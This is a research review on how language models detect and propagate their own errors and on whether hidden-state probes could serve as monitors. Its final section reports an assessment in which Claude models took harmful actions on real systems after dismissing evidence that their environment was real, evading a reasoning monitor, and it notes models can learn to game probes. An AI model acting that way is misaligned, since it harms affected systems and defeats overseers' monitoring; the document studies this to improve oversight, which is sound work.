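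| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | School mathematics | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Exam questions | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Hard reasoning | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

The last column is the most reliable. A language model did most of the sorting, and the share it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how its instructions were worded, while the propagated share stayed the same. Two people who labelled 500 of the cases agreed every time on whether the error had propagated. They judged that the automatic labels overstated how often errors were openly corrected and, on the hard reasoning problems, how often they propagated.

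Gemma and Llama propagated errors more often on harder problems. This was true even when the alteration was always a changed number. Gemma propagated 3.9% of such changes in school word problems but 64.5% in long arithmetic expressions, although it had solved all of these problems before the alteration.

The pattern fits the conflict theory of human error signals, which holds that people detect an error more easily when the correct response quickly becomes active. The right answer to an easy problem is readily available and can override the wrong step, whereas on a hard problem the model depends on what it has already written. But as with silent recovery, a model may have ignored an error by redoing an easy sum, without detecting the error.

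The low rates for the distilled model are hard to interpret because Jia and Mu altered steps in the written solution that follows its reasoning trace, not in the trace itself. If the trace was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

Probes on Gemma's hidden states predicted which of the three outcomes would follow with up to 75% accuracy, compared with about 67% for always guessing the most common outcome. Steering along one direction taken from a probe changed nothing. Steering along eight directions together, at the highest strength, changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the error had propagated. The directions came from a probe's weights, as in the similar failed attempt by Yuan and colleagues, and may not be the ones the model uses.

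### Doubt, and longer traces

People tend to slow down after an error, and the fifth prediction was that models would show a similar change. von Recum and colleagues measured two possible signs of it. Expressions of doubt became much more common immediately after an inserted step and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Traces also became longer. The table shows how much longer each trace was than the same model's original, excluding the inserted text.

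| Model | After a right step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +13.8% | +32.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.3% | +8.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.1% | +10.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5.0% | +13.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +4.6% | +20.0% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9.4% | +18.1% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +5.7% | +9.0% |
| QwQ-32B | +8.0% | +16.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +403.6% | +390.3% |

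In eight of the nine models, traces grew more after a wrong step than after a right one, and the median difference was about 9 percentage points. The same outside model wrote both kinds of step, so an unfamiliar style doesn't explain the difference. This is the closest result in these studies to post-error slowing, but the extra text may just be the model rejecting the wrong step and redoing it. Post-error slowing affects the next trial, after the mistake is over.

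The lengthening is also not specific to errors. In every model, inserting an unrelated Wikipedia passage lengthened traces far more than inserting a wrong step did, by 53% to 665%. One model wrote "Wait" after a correct inserted step, then confirmed that the step was right. The cause may be surprise, as in Notebaert and colleagues' account of post-error slowing. The models may be responding to text they would not have written, whether or not it is wrong.

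### Right answers that models abandon

A model that reconsiders its work can also abandon a right answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) split each reasoning trace at its line breaks and, after each piece, added a sentence that forced the model to answer at once. It counted a trace as harmful overthinking if the model gave a right answer at any point but a wrong one at the end. The paper tested two language models on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition.

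| Model | Test | Wrong at the end | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 44.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 | AIME | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 35.6% | 20.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME | 61.1% | 33.3% |

At least half of the wrong final answers therefore came from traces that would have given the right answer if stopped at the best moment. But a forced answer may be only a guess. A model that guessed among four options at five separate points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Guesses are much less likely to be right on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999, yet the rate there was higher. However, Qwen3 answered 25% of the AIME problems correctly without any reasoning, so it may have memorized some of them.

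In tests on models that also process images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for five pieces in a row. This cut the traces to about half their length but raised the share of abandoned right answers from 10% to 18%. A stable answer is evidently a poor sign that the model has finished correcting itself.

Models can also work out the right answer in their reasoning and still return to the wrong one. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gave models visual puzzles to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen, then examined 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3 and two Qwen3.8 models, whose full reasoning is visible. Each failure came from one decisive wrong belief, such as a misreading of the picture. The model questioned that belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, the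 model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it returned to the original mistake. In one puzzle, a model calculated where a falling block would land, stated this as its conclusion, and then submitted its original choice.

This behavioural result looks the most like detection without correction. It also resembles the finding by De Neys and colleagues that people doubt a tempting answer but give it anyway. However, the sample contains only failures, so it excludes any attempt in which doubt led the model to the right belief and then to a solution. The models may also question their correct beliefs just as often. Kimi K3 wrote an average of about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, which is long enough to question almost any belief. Without a false-alarm rate for comparison, the 89.4% hit rate can't show how well doubt tracks error.

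The 36 reversals are harder to dismiss, because in those cases the model had found evidence for the right solution. In 86% of them, its reasoning also cited a detail that wasn't in the picture. The model gave this false detail more weight than the real evidence, and it could have made that mistake without ignoring an error signal.

### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

A more direct approach is to let models take back their answers. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 452 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from five areas, and asked them after each one whether to keep or withdraw their answer. The main measure is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

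withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong answer) − P(withdraw | right answer)

A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points. Eight models each averaged at least 15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five models, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers and had deltas close to zero. Six more fell in between.

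DeepSeek R1 did the opposite and withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in every area. It got every question right in four of the five areas, so its withdraw delta can't be calculated for those four. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning brought up enough uncertainty to make it cautious about everything. But Qwen 80B Think, which also reasons at length, kept nearly all its answers.

Cacioli describes the five confident models as "consistent with monitoring without control", which would fit the first view. Their behaviour is also consistent with no monitoring, or with monitoring and a very strict criterion for withdrawing answers. Suppose a model has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.6, about what Gemma 3 27B showed on trivia, but withdraws only 0.1% of its right answers. z(0.001) is −3.09, so the z-score for wrong answers is −3.09 + 1.6 = −1.49, which means the model withdraws 6.8% of them. If 90%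 of its answers are right, it keeps more than 99% overall and counts as blanketly confident. A model with no sensitivity could keep just as many.

These models make too few errors for a few hundred questions to distinguish them. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, gave about 14 wrong answers in four of the areas combined. At a withdrawal rate of 6.8%, it would be expected to take back about one of them.

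A positive delta is ambiguous too, because a model could get one just by withdrawing its answers to hard questions.

To show monitoring without control, researchers need evidence of monitoring that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. They can loosen the criterion, for instance by telling the model to withdraw the 20% of its answers it rates least likely to be correct. If a delta of zero then becomes large, the model had information about its errors that its usual behaviour didn't show. If the delta stays at zero, researchers can look for an error signal in the hidden states, controlling for difficulty, and use patching to check whether the keep-or-withdraw decision depends on that signal. They can do this for Qwen 80B Think, whose weights are public, but only Google can do it for the Gemini models.

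### How to measure post-error slowing in models

None of these experiments shows whether a reasoning model works differently after an error of its own. A good test would use separate trials, as the human tasks do. A model could solve a long list of unrelated sums in one trace, so that a mistake on one wouldn't change the correct answer to the next. Whenever the model got a sum wrong, researchers would rerun the model from just before the wrong digit until it wrote the right one. They would then compare how it handled the next sum in the two versions, leaving out any text in which it went back to the earlier mistake. Neither the difficulty of the sums nor a gradual drift in the model's style could then explain a difference.

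The researchers would also need to vary the probability the model assigned to each digit, to separate a response to error from a response to surprise.

| | Digit the model found likely | Digit the model found unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Ordinary correct answer | Correct answer the model rarely writes |
| Wrong | Typical error of its own | Typical planted error |

If models respond to errors themselves, they should behave differently after wrong digits than after right ones in both columns. If they respond only to surprise, their behavior should differ between the columns but not between the rows. Von Recum and colleagues' results with Wikipedia text suggest that surprise matters a good deal, but a model could respond to both surprise and errors.

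Slowing could appear as more tokens on the next sum or more sentences that check the work. It could also appear as greater uncertainty about each token, which researchers can measure with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. If it gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. Entropy could rise after an error even when the text looks no different.

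The test would need about 1,600 solutions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in average solution length, assuming the standard deviation is half the average. Sampling several continuations from each mistake would help reach that number, although continuations from the same mistake are not fully independent.

Some models could also slow down or change their answers without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same layers repeatedly before answering. They read its preferred answer after every pass. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one option and then switched to another, and 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Researchers could count the number of passes before such a model's answer settles, which is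 a closer equivalent of human reaction time than text length is.

Recording probe scores in the same test would help separate the three views. It would support the first view if the error signal rises while the next sum looks entirely normal, and favour the second if slowing increases with the signal. If neither the signal nor performance on the next sum changes after most uncorrected errors, the third view is probably right about them.

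## Whether error signals could drive oversight

A probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. To catch a model's mistakes, people need only a score that separates right work from wrong and a useful way to respond when the score indicates an error. Researchers have tried using probes to stop a model once its answer looks right, make it try again when a step looks wrong, alert a person, and reward the model in training. The harm from a false alarm can range from a few extra tokens to a discarded right answer, so a probe that is good enough for one use may be useless for another.

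### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues used their probe to decide when a reasoning model should stop. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model worked through 500 competition problems, and the probe scored each answer the model proposed along the way. Once a score passed a set threshold, the researchers cut the trace there and took that answer as final.

With a threshold of 0.9, the model used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at 88.6%. At 0.85, it used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell to 88.2%, a difference of two problems. At 0.8, its accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that used a similar number of tokens but always stopped after a fixed number of answers.

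A probe used to decide when a model should stop reasoning doesn't need to be very accurate. If it marks a correct answer as wrong, the model continues as it would have without the probe. The harmful mistake is stopping at a wrong answer that the model would later have corrected, which should be rare because reasoning models seldom change their answers.

But a threshold is only useful if a given score means about the same thing on new problems. The probe trained on these competition problems predicted success well on similar ones, but on the harder AIME problems its scores were off by an average of 28 percentage points. On logic puzzles its AUROC was 0.63, and a probe trained on school word problems scored only 0.56.

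### Trying a step again

Sun and colleagues used an error detector to choose which steps a model should redo. Gemma 2 2B solved word problems that needed only addition, and a detector trained on isolated sums scored each of 685 steps. When the detector flagged a step, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo that equation.

The detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. With the best of five messages, the model corrected 11.8% of the 178, or 21 steps, and left all 22 right ones unchanged. With a message stating that the step was definitely wrong, the model did worse, correcting 9% of the errors and making one of the right steps wrong.

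Sun and colleagues say the method corrected up to 11% of wrong steps, but that counts only the errors the detector caught. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, as in the balanced set they describe, the detector missed nearly half of the errors and the method fixed about 6% of the total. Better detection would not have helped much, because in 157 of the 178 cases where the detector correctly flagged an error, the model repeated its mistake or made another.

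### What a false alarm costs

A general prompt to reconsider could do more good and more harm than a request to redo one sum, and Theron measured both effects. Theron cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's own confidence ratings with either 10% or 95%, and had the model continue eight times from each. For comparison, Theron did the same with sound solutions, cut at similar points. In half of the runs, Theron also instructed the model to recheck earlier steps whenever its rating fell below 50%.

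Without that instruction, a rating of 10% after a wrong step, rather than 95%, raised the share of right final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. After sound steps, the low rating reduced that share, by up to 22.8 points when the instruction was present. The models mostly reconsidered regardless of whether the step was wrong. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B backtracked in 92% of continuations after wrong steps and 92% after sound ones.

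Whether it is worth acting on a flag therefore depends on the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that point to real errors. Call this share *p*. Let *b* be the gain from injecting doubt after a wrong step and *c* the loss from injecting it after a sound one. The average change in accuracy per flag is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is positive only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

For Llama with the instruction, *b* is 15.9 points and *c* is 22.8, so the break-even precision is 22.8/38.7, or 59%. The table gives the same calculation for each model.

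| Model | Told to recheck | Gain after a wrong step (*b*) | Loss after a sound step (*c*) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 15.0 | 5.8 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 15.9 | 22.8 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81% |
| Phi-4 | No | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |
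| Phi-4 | Yes | 35.0 | 9.1 | 21% |

A break-even calculation needs a gain and a loss from the same model under the same instructions. The 22.5-point gain is Phi-4's and the 22.8-point loss is Llama's, so combining them would give a break-even of 50% that describes neither model.

Phi-4's losses are uncertain because they come from only 18 sound solutions, and the 9.1-point loss could be due to chance. Theron measured the gains against a rating of 95%, but a monitor in use would replace whatever rating the model had given. Measured against the model's own ratings, Mistral's gain without the instruction is only 1.8 points. If its loss stayed the same, its break-even precision would rise from 67% to 81%.

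Sun and colleagues' detector had a precision of 89%, above every value in the table, and the loss was zero with most of their messages. But 22 false alarms are too few to establish that the true loss rate is zero. It could be as high as about 13%, and with a gain of 11.8 points, the break-even precision could then be as high as 52%.

False alarms also accumulate over a solution. Theron gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps. If the first error is in step 6, the chance of reaching it without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over 100 sound steps, a plausible number for a long reasoning trace, the chance falls to 0.6%.

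### Alerts while the model writes

A monitor that alerts people during a conversation has to score the text as the model produces it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to do this for hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They focused on made-up names, dates and citations because each occupies a definite stretch of text. To produce the training labels, a language model with web search checked each name, date and citation.

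A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, and one trained together with small additions to the model's layers reached 0.90. A measure of disagreement among sampled answers scored 0.71. The probes also detected wrong solutions to competition mathematics, with AUROCs of about 0.87, although they were trained only on factual text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) later replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection.

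A user can't tell from an AUROC, even one as high as 0.90, how many alarms will be correct. Obeso and colleagues' best probe caught about 70% of the made-up items at a threshold where it also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The table applies those two rates to 10,000 items.

| Share of items that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,400 | 800 | 64% |
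| 5% | 350 | 950 | 27% |
| 1% | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |

The probe's AUROC is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. But as models improve and make fewer errors, a larger share of the same probe's alarms are false.

At an error rate of 5%, the probe's precision of 27% would be high enough for only one of the eight cases in Theron's experiment. To reach Llama's 59% while still catching 70% of errors, the probe could flag at most about 2.6% of correct items, instead of 10%. Sun and colleagues' detector had a precision of 89% on a set in which about half of the steps were wrong, but at an error rate of 5% its precision would fall to about 30%.

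A second check can filter out false alarms. Suppose a stronger model reviews every alarm in the 1% row and confirms 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. A person would then receive 63 real alarms and about 20 false ones, so 76% would be real. The stronger model would read only about a tenth of the items. But this calculation assumes that the stronger model isn't misled by the same things as the probe.

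Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that automatically stopped the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replaced its answer with an admission that it didn't know. Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so most of the answers the system flagged should have been wrong. Even so, substantially reducing the wrong answers meant losing about half of the right ones. The researchers concluded that their probes were not reliable enough for practical use.

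Imperfect labels limit how precisely anyone can measure these probes' accuracy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probes' apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the labelling missed.

Probes trained on one model could detect made-up items in another model's text almost as well as in their own model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.04. This suggests that the signal has little to do with a model's private knowledge of its own mistakes. That is an advantage for oversight, because a company could run the monitor on a separate model and leave the monitored model alone.

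### Machines that read a person's error signals

Engineers have faced the same problem with human brains. When a machine does something its user didn't want, the user's EEG shows an error-related potential, which resembles the waves that follow the user's own mistakes. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, these signals appear whether people operate a system or only watch one.

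Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of attempts to use error potentials. They concluded that a decoder can detect an error potential from a single trial, without the averaging across trials that ERN studies rely on, and that a machine can use it to correct its last action or to learn. For example, *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes a robot that corrected itself whenever a decoder detected an error potential in the person watching.

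Detecting errors is harder during continuous control, because the decoder has no cue to when an error might occur. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robotic arm towards a target. On 30% of trials the arm stopped unexpectedly, and the person regained control if the decoder detected an error potential. The decoder had a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8%, close to the performance of Obeso and colleagues' probes. If those rates apply to whole trials, about 69% of the alarms were correct. At the same rates, only about 10% would be correct if the arm failed on 2% of trials.

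A person watching a robot is an independent evaluator in Fleming and Daw's sense, because they have their own idea of what the robot should do. A probe, however, reads the same system that made the mistake.

However, when automation turns operators into supervisors, they become less vigilant, rely too much on systems that seldom fail, and lose track of what the system is doing. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes this "out-of-the-loop" problem and proposes using the brain's error signals to study it and perhaps counter it. The paper notes, though, that researchers know much less about how people monitor a system's errors than about how they monitor their own. The problem would also affect anyone whose job was to wait for a probe's alerts.

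### Probe scores as rewards

Error potentials can also train a machine, and this use tolerates more noise. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a robot learned from the error potentials of the people interacting with it. The decoder's accuracy, averaged over errors and correct actions, was about 90%, though with a real robot it ranged from 73% to 98% across people. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, the devices learned to move correctly even though average accuracy was only 72.5% to 74.3%.

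Machines could learn from an imperfect decoder of error signals because random mistakes average out. If a decoder is right 74% of the time, the majority of nine independent readings is right 94% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove systematic mistakes, so if a decoder always classifies the same wrong action as correct, the machine will learn to repeat it.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied the idea to language models. Their method for reducing hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B works as follows:

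1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates the chance that each is made up.
2. If that chance is high enough, a separate prompt asks the model to keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning uses those scores, together with ratings of clarity and relevance, as the reward.

The full system, in which the probes also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less after training. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing contributed 35, apparently because it then hallucinated less in the rest of the answer, and the corrections themselves contributed 13. Without the reward training, the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by about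 30%, roughly half of the full benefit.

The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, 63 per answer, so it had not simply become vaguer. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check everything by web search. However, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the results, so the 58% would not reflect any kinds of errors that Gemini consistently misses.

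The probes were also more accurate than Gemma's own ratings for selecting corrections. When the researchers generated 256 attempts at each correction, selecting by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting by Gemma's ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that was missing from its ratings.

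Training a model against a probe may make the probe less informative, because the model can learn to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues therefore computed the training rewards from a frozen copy of the original model.

### From miscalculation to misconduct

The same methods might help catch models that do something harmful, because a model's text can mislead a monitor that reads nothing else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an example in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In several tests, the instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models took harmful actions that affected real systems, and they tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real.

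Anthropic showed separate copies of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. The model's original reasoning had clearly identified the system as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed this incident because it classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning.

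The hidden states showed faint signs of doubt. Anthropic used a tool that turns hidden states into written descriptions. In 234 actions, the model described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the tool produced a description of the surroundings as real, with nothing similar in the nearby text. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can include fabricated details. The model had also just read material from real systems, so the hidden states may have contained evidence that the surroundings were real without any judgement about that evidence.

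A second difficulty is that awareness of possible harm hardly affected what the model did. At one decision point, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful action in about 45% of runs either way. It stopped taking that action only when a line of text explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

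Feeding an alarm back to the model, as in Theron's experiment, would therefore be an unreliable safeguard. Timing also matters, since a reminder of which systems were off limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An alarm that pauses the model and alerts a person doesn't rely on the model to stop itself.

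The main objection is that a miscalculation and a harmful choice may not produce the same signal. A wrong sum differs from the intended result, whereas a model that deliberately does something harmful may carry out every step correctly. Somon and colleagues note that genuine errors produce a larger Pe in people than intentional ones, which hints at this difference. Probes trained on one kind of mistake often do poorly on another, so there is little reason to expect a probe trained on arithmetic errors to detect sabotage.

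The Anthropic incidents fall somewhere in between. The model's conclusion, "This is a simulation", was factually wrong, so an error probe might in principle flag it. But the model reached that conclusion repeatedly, and probes do worse on errors that a model makes consistently. Training a probe on examples of models explaining away inconvenient evidence would be a more direct approach, but invented examples might not resemble real ones.

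Rarity is an even greater problem for misconduct than for errors. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, made up of seven runs. A probe that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have raised about 48,000 false alarms. Anthropic searched in stages, and the first scan passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review.

### Requirements for a deployable monitor

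Developers would need to report a monitor's precision (the share of its alarms that are right) and recall (the share of errors it catches) in ordinary use, with a threshold chosen in advance. These figures can look much worse than an AUROC. The probe that Prasad and colleagues used to spot made-up claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, 85% of its alarms were right, but it caught only 56% of the made-up claims.

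A probe should also beat simpler monitors, such as a second model of similar ability that reads the same text, or a fresh copy of the model that sees the evidence without the reasoning, as in Anthropic's test. The 79% from that test is only a hit rate, and it means little unless we also know how often fresh copies mistake simulated systems for real ones.

Developers would have to measure the gains and losses from automatic responses on the model they intend to deploy, compared with leaving it alone. They would have to repeat these tests whenever they changed the model, because further training can alter the hidden states that a probe reads. Somewhat reassuringly, Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes chose corrections equally well whether they used the original model's hidden states or the trained model's.

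A monitor needs more testing when its target is rare. If it raises no false alarms on 300 sound steps, its false-alarm rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless cases, which are easy to collect, but real cases of misconduct are harder to get. Even if a monitor caught all seven runs that Anthropic found, and those runs were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches more than 65% of such cases.
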